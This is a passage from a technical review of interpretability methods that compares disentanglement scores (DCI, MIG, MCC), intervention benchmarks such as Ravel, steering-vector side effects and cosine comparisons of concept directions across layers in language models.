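Researchers developed other disentanglement scores before the work on concept directions, mostly for models that learn to represent images with a few coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_d$. These scores compare the coordinates with known factors $f_1, \dots, f_M$, such as an object's shape, size and position.

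DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The researcher trains a model to predict each factor from all the coordinates and records the importance $R_{ij}$ of coordinate $j$ for factor $i$. With $p_{ij} = R_{ij} / \sum_k R_{kj}$, the disentanglement of coordinate $j$ is

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ij} \log_M p_{ij}.$$

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for predicting all of them. The overall score averages the coordinates' scores, giving more weight to more important coordinates. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor and is higher when the factor depends on fewer coordinates. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

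The mutual information gap (MIG) rewards a factor for being concentrated in one coordinate. Mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor, MIG takes the coordinate with the most information about it, $z_*$, and the runner-up, $z_\circ$, and averages

$$\frac{I(f_i; z_*) - I(f_i; z_\circ)}{H(f_i)}$$

over the factors, where the entropy $H(f_i)$ is the total uncertainty about the factor.

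The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different coordinate, chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest correlations, and averages them:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_\pi \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left|\mathrm{corr}(f_i, z_{\pi(i)})\right|.$$

The three scores differ greatly for simple representations of sentiment and formality. The table shows scores for independent labels and no noise. DCI is computed from linear predictions, with all coordinates scaled to equal variance.

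| Coordinates | DCI disentanglement | MIG | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a,\ b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a,\ b$, rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| $a,\ a,\ b,\ b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a + 0.6b,\ 0.8b$ (the two-concept example) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| $a + 0.6b,\ 0$ | 0.05 | 1 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a single coordinate contains both concepts and gets a perfect MIG score. The four possible values of $a + 0.6b$ determine both labels, and the other coordinate contains no information about either, so the gap is as large as it can be. MIG does not measure whether a coordinate contains more than one factor. MCC's weakness is that correlated factors raise it. With a correlation of 0.5 between the labels, the coordinates $a,\ a$ would get an MCC of 0.75 without representing formality.

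### Why studies found that the scores disagree

The disagreement also affects which model a researcher chooses. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, trained image models with 36 combinations of settings on each of two datasets and ranked them by various scores. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some pairs of scores tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

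Carbonneau and colleagues also tested the scores on artificial representations with known properties. For pure noise, DCI based on lasso regression, which pushes many weights to zero, gave disentanglement and completeness scores above 0.3, because the weights that remain by chance look like a tidy match between coordinates and factors. MIG fell to 0 whether each factor appeared in two identical coordinates or four. Completeness based on random forests, a more flexible kind of prediction model, distinguished the two cases, falling to 0.7 with two copies and 0.4 with four. They recommend the random-forest version of DCI as the best all-round choice, although it needs a lot of computation and careful tuning.

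In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed cases in which DCI gives a score that is too high or too low. In one case, the first of two coordinates has an importance of 1 for one factor and 0 for the other, while the second has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. The second coordinate is mixed and scores only 0.53, but it has so little weight that the total is still 0.957. In another case, each of 11 coordinates has 80% of its importance for its own factor and 2% for each of the others, and the total is only 0.6. Whether that is too low is debatable, because a fifth of each coordinate's importance belongs to other factors. The 0.957 is more worrying because a good coordinate hides a bad one, so researchers should look at the scores of individual coordinates.

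Sepliarskaia and colleagues also report that MIG passes both of their tests. But they test MIG against its own criterion, that each factor should affect only one coordinate, rather than the criterion they use for DCI. The last row of the table meets MIG's criterion.

In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) call a representation modular if each part of it depends only on its own factor. Three of their artificial representations weren't modular but got a perfect 1.00 from both MIG and DCI disentanglement. Their own modularity scores for these three ranged from 0.01 to 0.74. These scores may be lower partly because their definition fixes in advance which part belongs to which factor, while DCI and MIG accept any assignment. Their scores also gave perfect modularity to a representation that was the same for every input, so they measure informativeness separately. Purity means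 little without retention for the same reason.

### Assumptions that fail in language models

The low scores for the rotated coordinates are the most obvious problem with using DCI and MIG on language models. After $a$ and $b$ are rotated by 45 degrees, both concepts are still as easy to read and change along their directions, but DCI and MIG fall from 1 to 0. Carbonneau and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that a good score should be robust to it. The concept directions in a language model needn't line up with the individual coordinates of its activations, so low scores on those coordinates wouldn't show that the concepts are entangled.

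One solution is to apply the scores to the readings $w_j \cdot h$ along the concept directions instead of the raw coordinates. The clean reading directions in the two-concept example then score 1 on all three measures. Some work on steering several concepts at once also uses DCI. However, perfect scores for the readings would not measure the effect of adding the corresponding vectors to an activation.

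The scores also assume that each factor needs only one dimension, or at least reward representations in which it does. Carbonneau and colleagues note that even an angle is often better represented by two coordinates, its sine and cosine, because a single number jumps at the end of a full turn. Speaker identity in HuBERT needs far more dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to estimate speaker subspaces from 1,172 speakers and tested them on new speakers. With 40 dimensions, retention was 60.9% and leakage was 39.7%. With 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, retention rose to 77.4% and leakage fell to 6.9%, but purity with respect to phones dropped from 89.0% to 30.2%. None of the sizes they tried both contained speaker identity well and kept phones out.

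The hardest assumption to fix is that the researcher knows all the factors. For artificial images, a program sets the shape, colour and position of every object, but nobody has a complete list of the factors behind a web page. Carbonneau and colleagues tested a perfect representation with eight factors and found that DCI and MIG hardly changed when they measured only some of the factors. The scores are therefore usable with an incomplete list, but they can't detect when a coordinate also encodes an unlisted factor. DCI can still give a perfect score to a coordinate that encodes both sentiment and sarcasm if nobody has labelled sarcasm. Purity and interference have the same limitation, because each compares the subspace with one labelled concept at a time.

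## Testing isolation by changing the model's activations

Decoding tests show what a classifier can extract from an activation, but later layers may not use that information. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which stores sentiment twice as $h = (s, s)$, uses only the first copy in later layers. A probe on the second copy still classifies every review correctly, but changing that copy has no effect on the model's output. To find out which copy the model uses, a researcher has to change each one while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

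Decoding can also miss side effects. In the two-concept example, the clean reading direction $w$ has the best possible purity, but adding it to the activations makes the text more casual. An intervention test therefore has to check both whether the intended concept changes and whether the others stay the same.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

*Ravel* does this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a candidate subspace for a city's country, a researcher runs the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and saves the activation at the last token of "Tokyo". The researcher then runs a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and replaces only the part of the Paris activation that lies inside the subspace. If $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace, the new activation is

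$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + P\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}}).$$

After the swap, the model should answer "Japan", but it should still answer that people in Paris speak French and that Paris is in Europe. Unlike a large steering vector, the swap only inserts values that the model produced for a real sentence.

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The combined score is their mean:

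$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

The benchmark mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly without any intervention. It tests each method on either new entities or new prompt wordings. The table gives each method's combined score for Llama2-7B, in percent, at that method's best layer.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New entities | New wordings |
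|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | components that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned features that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | subspace whose removal hides the attribute from a linear classifier | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary masking | single coordinates, chosen by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
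| Multi-task masking | the same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | subspace found by training on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | the same, also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, each with its own direction. It learns the features without labels, so a researcher has to find out afterwards which features belong to which concept.

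A useful baseline for the combined score is 50%. If the model answers every unchanged prompt correctly, an intervention that does nothing gets 50%, from a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. An intervention that successfully swaps every attribute at once also gets 50%, from a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. PCA, the sparse autoencoder and full replacement all scored below 50%, and the best method was only 10 to 16 points above it. Full replacement probably scored below 50% because the model also uses information about the city from other tokens or layers. Since opposite failures can produce the same combined score, researchers should report the cause and isolation scores separately.

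Multi-task DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same two goals that the benchmark scores. Its score is therefore weaker evidence for a general ranking of methods, but more useful for finding out what is possible, because if a method optimised for isolation can't separate two attributes, weaker methods are unlikely to. Multi-task DAS also changed a subspace with about 4% of the activation's dimensions, or roughly 160, so its score isn't evidence that a single direction can isolate an attribute. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score.

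Some pairs of attributes, including country and language, and latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, but language and continent could be separated. With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent feature also changed the time zone 62% of the time, while multi-task DAS mostly avoided such effects. For the country attribute, the isolation score with multi-task DAS rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

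A subspace may fail on one of these pairs even if it isolates a single attribute. A city's country determines its continent, so a perfect score requires the model to place Paris in both Japan and Europe. If the model infers the continent from the country, changing a subspace that holds only the country will change both answers and lower its isolation score. The test is fairer for attributes that can vary independently, as causally separable concepts can.

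### Measuring every concept while steering one

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) groups *Ravel* with two later benchmarks, AxBench and MIB, and summarises the results as showing that sparse autoencoders generally do worse than simple supervised methods, such as probes and differences of means. AxBench and MIB test how well a method steers one concept at a time, so Mueller and colleagues designed an experiment that measures the effect on every labelled concept at once.

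The researchers wrote a grammar that generates sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The training set has 382,459 sentences. By repeating some of them, the researchers could set the correlation between science and positive sentiment anywhere from 0 to 1. The test set of 1,007 sentences had no such correlation.

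They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features did well on most of the correlational scores. By the DCI measure, most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Ordinary probes had a clearly higher mean correlation coefficient than the autoencoders until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. The researchers therefore expected that steering a feature might affect its own concept too weakly but would not affect the other concepts.

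To steer towards a value such as "science", they took the feature whose activation $f_i$ correlated most with that value and set it to five times its largest value in the training data. With $d_i$ as the feature's direction, this amounts to

$$h' = h + \big(5 \max f_i - f_i\big)\, d_i.$$

A linear probe on the model's final layer then measured how the logit of every concept value changed. In the resulting effect matrix $S$, $S_{ij}$ is the change in the logit of value $j$ when the researcher steers towards value $i$. Ideally, the diagonal is positive, the entries for competing values of the same concept are negative, and all other entries are zero.

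Two scores summarise the matrix. Selectivity compares the intended effect of a feature with its effects on other concepts, and independence compares it with the effects that other concepts' features have on the same value:

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}.$$

The sums leave out all values of the concept that $i$ belongs to. A feature for science that also changes tense, voice and sentiment has low selectivity. If the features for tense, voice and sentiment all change how scientific a text is, science has low independence.

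Neither score has an upper limit, because the denominator excludes the intended effect. The scores also depend on the number of values tested. With the eleven values here, each denominator sums seven to nine terms, so a vector that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. Adding more concepts to the test would lower the scores even if the features stayed the same.

The table gives the averages over all concept values. The "shift" autoencoder is a variant that learns from differences between pairs of activations.

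| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

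A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over about eight other values, so the average one is roughly 40% as large as the intended effect. Some features did much better, with selectivity up to 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently make the scores worse, so correlation can't be the main cause of the side effects.

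Part of the explanation may be that the correlational scores measure how a feature's activation $f_i$ responds to the text, while steering adds the direction $d_i$. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept and those that control it. They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated influence on the final-layer probe. This made the effects larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly.

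### Effects that add up can still be side effects

Side effects could also arise because features interact, for example if steering towards science has a different effect on sentiment when the tense changes too. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately, adding the two effects, and comparing the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the actual effect with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. They conclude that the features operate in separate subspaces but still change many concepts.

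The two-concept example shows how this is possible. Use the clean reading directions for sentiment, $(1, -0.75)$, and formality, $(0, 1.25)$, as steering vectors. Their effect matrix is

| Vector added | Change in sentiment | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reading direction | $+1.56$ | $-0.94$ |
| Formality reading direction | $-0.94$ | $+1.56$ |

Adding both vectors raises each concept by 0.62, exactly the sum of the separate effects, even though each vector has a side effect 60% as large as its intended effect. Effects add like this in any linear system, so additivity can't show that a vector changes only one concept.

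Additivity can't show that two features use separate subspaces either. In a linear system, adding the same vector twice has exactly twice the effect, so even a pair of identical features would pass. The test may be uninformative for the shift autoencoders, because the researchers trained them on the final layer, where the probe is also applied, and a linear probe's response to two added vectors is always the sum of its responses to each. The results for the other autoencoders are more informative because they come from steering in the middle of the model, and the layers between there and the probe could have produced interactions.

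If additivity holds, a researcher can still use a measured effect matrix to predict the effect of steering several concepts together, and perhaps to choose a combination whose side effects cancel. In the example above, adding 0.6 times the formality vector to the sentiment vector removes the effect on formality and changes sentiment by 1.0.

It is unclear how far these findings extend to the concept directions in earlier sections. The experiment steered only autoencoder features, one at a time, although each concept was spread over about ten of them. It didn't measure how selective steering with a difference of means is. The probe was close to chance at predicting the wrong concepts on unsteered sentences, which rules out the simplest measurement error, but steering to five times a feature's maximum may produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data. A few generated samples changed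 in the intended way. For example, when the researchers steered Gemma towards science, it continued "Once upon a time" with a passage about a girl with congenital heart disease.

### Removing a concept from image representations

Directions that detect a concept well don't reliably have small side effects when removed from image models either. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of computing concept directions. It removed a concept by projecting out its direction and measured the effects with two new scores.

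Cross-concept robustness measures how well a direction $v_c$ still detects its own concept after someone removes another concept's direction $v_j$. It takes the worst case over all other concepts:

$$\text{CCR}(v_c) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{\text{AUC of } v_c \text{ after removing } v_j}{\text{AUC of } v_c \text{ before}}.$$

Collateral damage is the drop in accuracy on a separate task for images that don't contain the removed concept. With celebrity photos, the task was to classify the person as male or not, and the removed concepts were other facial attributes. Another test added a watermark to images, which made a classifier less accurate, and measured how much of that loss remained after projecting out the watermark's direction.

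| | Linear support vector machine | Difference of means | Autoencoder version of AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, celebrity photos | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Cross-concept robustness | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Highest cosine with another concept | 0.17 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Collateral damage, points of accuracy | 0.02 | 15.3 | 0.01 |
| Watermark loss remaining, two test cases | 39%, 69% | 11%, 19% | 24%, 66% |

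The support vector machine, which finds the maximum-margin direction, caused almost no collateral damage on the photos, while the difference of means lowered accuracy by 15 points. But the difference of means undid much more of the harm from the watermark. This fits the two-concept example, where removing a reading direction leaves part of the concept behind. The difference of means removes more of the concept, but also whatever is correlated with it in the sample. Many facial attributes are correlated with sex in celebrity photos, which probably explains the 15-point drop.

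AurA weights each coordinate by how well it detects the concept on its own. Applied to autoencoder features, it gave nearly every concept a direction almost identical to some other concept's, but it had the lowest collateral damage in the table. Low collateral damage is therefore not evidence that a direction represents one concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that AUC and similar detection scores are poor substitutes for measuring side effects. The watermark results also show that a projection that removes very little does very little damage, so researchers should report side effects together with how well the removal worked.

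### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that changes only the intended concept may not be the direction in which the model represents it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the linear approximation of a steering effect. For a text $x$, adding $\alpha v$ at some layer changes the logits by about $\alpha J(x)\,v$, where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian from that layer to the output. If $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

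$$J(x)\,(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect. The same holds for any multiple of $v_0$, so infinitely many different directions are equivalent.

In the example from the start of this section, the activation is $(s, s)$ and later layers use only the first coordinate. The Jacobian is therefore zero for the second coordinate, so adding $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -5)$ has the same effect, even though the first and last have a cosine of only 0.20. Adding $(1, -5)$ makes the text more positive, but its reading as a monitor is $s - 5s = -4s$, which falls as the text becomes more positive.

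Behaviour alone can't determine which direction to choose, but other evidence can narrow down the choice. The difference of means recovers $(1, 1)$, because both coordinates change with sentiment, and the gradient of the output recovers $(1, 0)$, because only the first coordinate affects the output. Each is a reasonable answer to a different question.

But the proof has a gap. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they have the same effect on every text. Since the Jacobian depends on the text, a single $v_0$ would have to satisfy $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$ for all texts. They argue that each Jacobian has such vectors, but not that the Jacobians have one in common. An approximate version of the claim is more plausible, since many directions may have only small effects in all the texts a researcher tests.

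They tested this approximate version in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, they computed a difference of means $v$ from 50 contrastive pairs. They then compared steering with $v$ to steering with $v$ plus a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the trait in the outputs for 100 test prompts. They measured the effect of adding the random vector with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. The average absolute value of $d$ was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. If the outputs varied independently, chance alone would give about 0.11, so the random vectors made almost no measurable difference.

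That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because its strength depends on the length of $v$. If $v$ has length 5 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 1, the sum still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with $v$, so there is little reason to expect the behaviour to change. A more demanding test would be to add random vectors as long as $v$ or longer and measure the length at which the effect changes.

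Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference of means with a PCA direction from the same data. The cosine between the two directions ranged from $-0.54$ to $0.32$, but steering with them produced similar trait scores, with Cohen's $d$ no larger than about 0.25. Even two Llama sentiment vectors with a cosine of $-0.54$ produced similar sentiment scores ($d = 0.19$). Both vectors may work equally well, or neither may have had much effect at the strength used. The second explanation is more likely if the signs of the PCA directions were left arbitrary, because about half of the PCA directions that had an effect should then have pushed the trait the wrong way. Adding a third condition without steering would distinguish the two explanations.

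Other results fit the claim less well. With 50 random directions per trait, the average $d$ was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In another experiment, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* attributes these high values to greater variance in the classifier's scores. But Cohen's $d$ divides by the spread of the scores, so extra variance should usually lower $d$.

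The paper also estimates how many directions have no effect, but from the variance of activations on 200 prompts instead of the Jacobian. Only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions had more than negligible variance. Activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 200 dimensions, even if the model uses more. Changing activations along a direction may also have a large effect even if they rarely vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions with negligible variance are the same as those with no effect.

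The central warning is more convincing than the experiments. A successful steering test shows that a vector has a component that later layers use, but not that the rest of the vector belongs to the concept. The rest matters when someone uses the same vector to read the concept from the model's activations.

### Comparing steering vectors with autoencoder features

If behaviour can't identify the right direction, one could compare a steering vector with directions found by another method. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla did this for 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. He split each steering vector into features with a sparse autoencoder and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20.

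The methods recovered the right feature for at most 0.4% of concepts at any layer, or about four of the 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance, which is 0.12% for 20 random picks from an autoencoder with 16,384 features. Vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the concept features. Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped more with the autoencoder's features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax.

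The overlap with formatting features is the strongest evidence that the steering vectors don't isolate one concept. It suggests that such vectors often also capture properties correlated with the concept, such as list formatting when the positive texts contain more lists.

The missing concept features are harder to interpret, because the autoencoder may be the cause. Autoencoder features isolated attributes poorly in *Ravel*, and in Mueller and colleagues' experiment each concept was spread over about ten features. A vector composed equally of 100 orthogonal features has a cosine of only 0.1 with each, so it could represent a broad concept well without any one feature standing out. A feature's label can also be wrong. And an autoencoder trained to split up whole activations may not split up a difference between activations in the same way.

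A positive control would help settle this. A researcher could take a feature's own direction, mix in increasing amounts of other features and noise, and see when the test stops recovering the feature. If the test fails even on vectors that contain a substantial share of the right feature, its failure on steering vectors isn't informative. If it succeeds on those mixtures, its failure on steering vectors is good evidence that they work through something other than that feature. That still wouldn't show that steering vectors have side effects, which only an effect matrix or a similar test can measure.

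*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026) avoids the mismatch between activations and differences by training a small autoencoder on the differences. To get these, the method pairs each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts and subtracts one from the other. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the differences as sums of a few basis vectors. A language model judge describes the effect of each basis vector by comparing steered and unsteered answers, and several judges keep only the vectors with clear, relevant and distinct effects.

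In one experiment, the positive texts were unsafe answers and the negative texts were safe ones. The "unsafe" difference of means contained parts related to refusal, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in targeted ways. Identifying these parts is more useful than a low purity score because it shows the researcher what to remove. The distinct effects of the final basis vectors are weaker evidence that the original vector splits neatly into concepts, because the judges discarded vectors whose effects overlapped. The paper presents this filter as part of the method, which is reasonable if the goal is a usable set of vectors, and says it doesn't use "disentanglement" in the strict sense.

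### Steering strength, fluency, judges and random vectors

A longer vector usually has larger side effects, so comparing two vectors at their original lengths can make the weaker one look cleaner. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* therefore scales every vector to the same length, relative to the average activation:

$$a' = a + c\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations from the negative texts and $c$ sets the strength. This also makes strengths more comparable between models whose activations differ in size.

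Two vectors of equal length can have different effects. A vector with a large component that doesn't affect the model will change the intended concept less and may also have fewer side effects. To test isolation, it's better to adjust the strengths until both vectors change the intended concept by the same amount, then compare the side effects. If one vector reaches that amount only at a strength that makes the text incoherent, that is also worth reporting. Testing several strengths allows comparisons at equal length and at equal effect, and shows whether the side effects grow in proportion to the intended effect.

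Loss of fluency can look like a change in many concepts. If steering towards positive sentiment makes the model repeat itself, a classifier may rate the text as less formal, less polite and less truthful, even though the vector is unrelated to those concepts. A researcher can check for this by computing the probability the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. Repetitive text can be very probable, however, so the researcher should also count repeated phrases and read some samples. The unsteered output needs the same checks. In one of Mueller and colleagues' examples, Pythia-70M repeated "the one who is" even without steering.

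The measured effects also depend on how the researcher measures the concepts. Final-layer probes take little compute and give a graded score, but they measure an activation rather than the text. Classifiers trained on text, which Venkatesh and Kurapath used, measure the text directly, and a language model can judge almost any concept. With any of these methods, the score for one concept can depend on another. If a judge rates cheerful texts as less formal, every sentiment vector will appear to change formality. Researchers can detect this by first running the judge on unsteered texts with all combinations of the two concepts, much as Mueller and colleagues checked their probes. They should also hide from the judge which vector produced each text.

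Random vectors are the baseline for both parts of the test. They should have the same length as the steering vector and be added at the same layer and tokens. If they change formality as much as the sentiment vector does, the side effect on formality probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from an overlap between the two concepts. Vectors recomputed from shuffled labels, as in the baseline for cosines, are a stricter control because they stay in the part of activation space that the texts' activations occupy. For an effect matrix, the same controls show how much of the denominator is noise, since every small random change counts as a side effect once its sign is removed.

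## Comparing directions across layers

A sentiment direction can be computed from the activations at each layer, so a model with 32 layers has 32 candidates. Researchers compare directions from different layers when they choose where to steer, or when the directions for two concepts work best at different layers. The cosine is easy to compute because all the vectors have the same number of entries, but it can be near zero for distant layers even if the later layers kept everything the earlier one represented.

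### Why the layers look comparable

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The difference of means therefore accumulates. At a later layer $m$ it is

$$\Delta_m = \Delta_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{m-1} \delta_k,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the average difference between the two groups in what layer $k$ adds. The earlier direction is one term of the later one, so it seems natural to compare them directly.

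Later layers can lower the cosine between the original direction and the current one without removing the original component. Suppose each layer adds something at right angles to the existing difference of means, and that difference doubles in length every two layers. Its cosine with the original is then 0.5 after two layers, 0.25 after four and 0.06 after eight. The original component is still there at full length, so projecting onto the original direction separates the two groups by the same gap as before. If the layers had instead cancelled that component and rewritten the concept along a new axis, the cosine would also be near zero, but projecting onto the original direction would no longer separate the groups.

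Normalisation also complicates the comparison. If the whole activation is ten times as long at a later layer, a component of unchanged length has about a tenth of its former weight in that layer's rescaled input.

### Risk-taking directions eight layers apart

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured how quickly directions change with depth. They built risk-taking directions with nine methods in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some methods used instructions such as "Take maximum risks", others used the model's choices in gambling games, and others used descriptions of risk-takers or broad personality profiles.

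The absolute cosine between a direction and its version two layers away was about 0.5. At eight layers away, it was close to the value for random vectors. The cosine dropped with distance in all four models. Estimation error can't be the main reason for the drop, because error of similar size at every layer would lower all the cosines alike instead of making them fall with distance.

The one exception was a direction built from the model's responses while it played a bold or a cautious persona. Versions of this direction taken 14 to 16 layers apart still had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5. That stability didn't make it better at controlling behaviour. It changed the model's answers to questionnaires, but neither it nor any other direction built from descriptions of people clearly changed the model's behaviour in the gambling games at the standard strength.

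### Averaging cosines or averaging vectors

Kocielnik and colleagues compare two concepts over a range of layers by computing the cosine within each layer and then averaging the cosines. On their data, averaging each concept's vectors over the layers first and then taking one cosine gave a result that differed from theirs by a factor of about eight.

A three-dimensional example shows how averaging the vectors first can go wrong.

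| | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Average vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | (1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Direction B | (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Cosine between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each direction is at right angles to its own later version, as in the risk-taking data, but the angle between the two directions is the same at both layers. Their shared component changes sign between the layers, so averaging the vectors cancels it. Averaging can also make the directions look more similar than they are. If the shared component stays the same and the other two change sign, both averages are $(1, 0, 0)$ and have a cosine of 1.

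The failure comes from components that cancel when vectors from different layers are averaged. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute it to the vectors being nearly orthogonal, but orthogonality alone would not cause it. If layer 18 used three new coordinates for the same pair of vectors, the averages would still have a cosine of 0.5. Nobody can tell in advance which components will cancel, which is reason enough to compare directions only within a layer.

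The within-layer average can also hide a change of sign, because Kocielnik and colleagues average absolute values. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3 at one layer and −0.3 at the next, the average is 0.3, as it would be if the cosine stayed at 0.3. Plotting the signed cosine at each layer would show the reversal.

### When distant layers do agree

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* studies vectors meant to make models mention a cue. It argues that directions at different depths "live in a shared space and are comparable" because the residual stream is additive. It then compares vectors for different cues, each at its own layer.

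In Gemma-3 12B, some of these cosines were high. The vector for the professor cue, from layer 15, and the vector for the insider tip, from layer 41, had a cosine of 0.82, which would be very unlikely if directions always became unrelated within eight layers.

The two results may differ because of the tokens the researchers used. The risk-taking directions mostly came from the last token of the prompt. The cue vectors came from activations averaged over the whole response, and so did the persona direction, the one exception in the risk-taking study. Averaging over many tokens could remove the word-by-word content that each layer changes and leave something more constant. Alternatively, a few coordinates with very large values may dominate the Gemma vectors at every depth. That would also fit a cosine of −0.84 between two cue vectors from layers 15 and 33 of the smaller Gemma-3 4B. Comparing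 directions computed from shuffled labels at the same two layers would show how much of the agreement is unrelated to cues.

A low cosine between vectors from different layers is harder to interpret than a high one. In Gemma-3 12B, the vector for the grader cue came from layer 7, and its cosines with the other three vectors were between −0.13 and −0.20. When the researchers instead built all four vectors from templated responses at layer 24, the grader vector's cosines with the others were 0.87 to 0.94. The construction method changed as well as the layer, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the early layer is the most likely reason the grader vector first looked different.

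We can compute the cosine between directions from two layers if the layers share a space, but the directions are comparable only if a vector has the same role at both layers. A researcher can test this by using the direction from layer 10, for example, for reading and steering at layer 18, and comparing how well it works with how well layer 18's own direction does.

A more exact test follows an added vector through the model. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, did this for concepts such as toxicity, irony and sentiment in the GPT-2 family. They approximate the effect of each layer on a small change $\delta$ in the last token's activation by a matrix, so that $\delta$ becomes $A_\ell\,\delta$, and estimate a new concept direction $v_\ell$ at every depth. Adding $v_k$ before layer $k$ should then change the final reading of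 the concept by

$$g_k \approx v_L \cdot \big(A_{L-1} \cdots A_{k+1} A_k\, v_k\big),$$

where $v_L$ is the direction at the end of the model. They compressed each matrix to 32 dimensions and compared the predictions with the measured effects at every layer. In GPT-2-large, the rank correlations were 0.99 or higher for every task. The average was only 0.77 in the smallest model.

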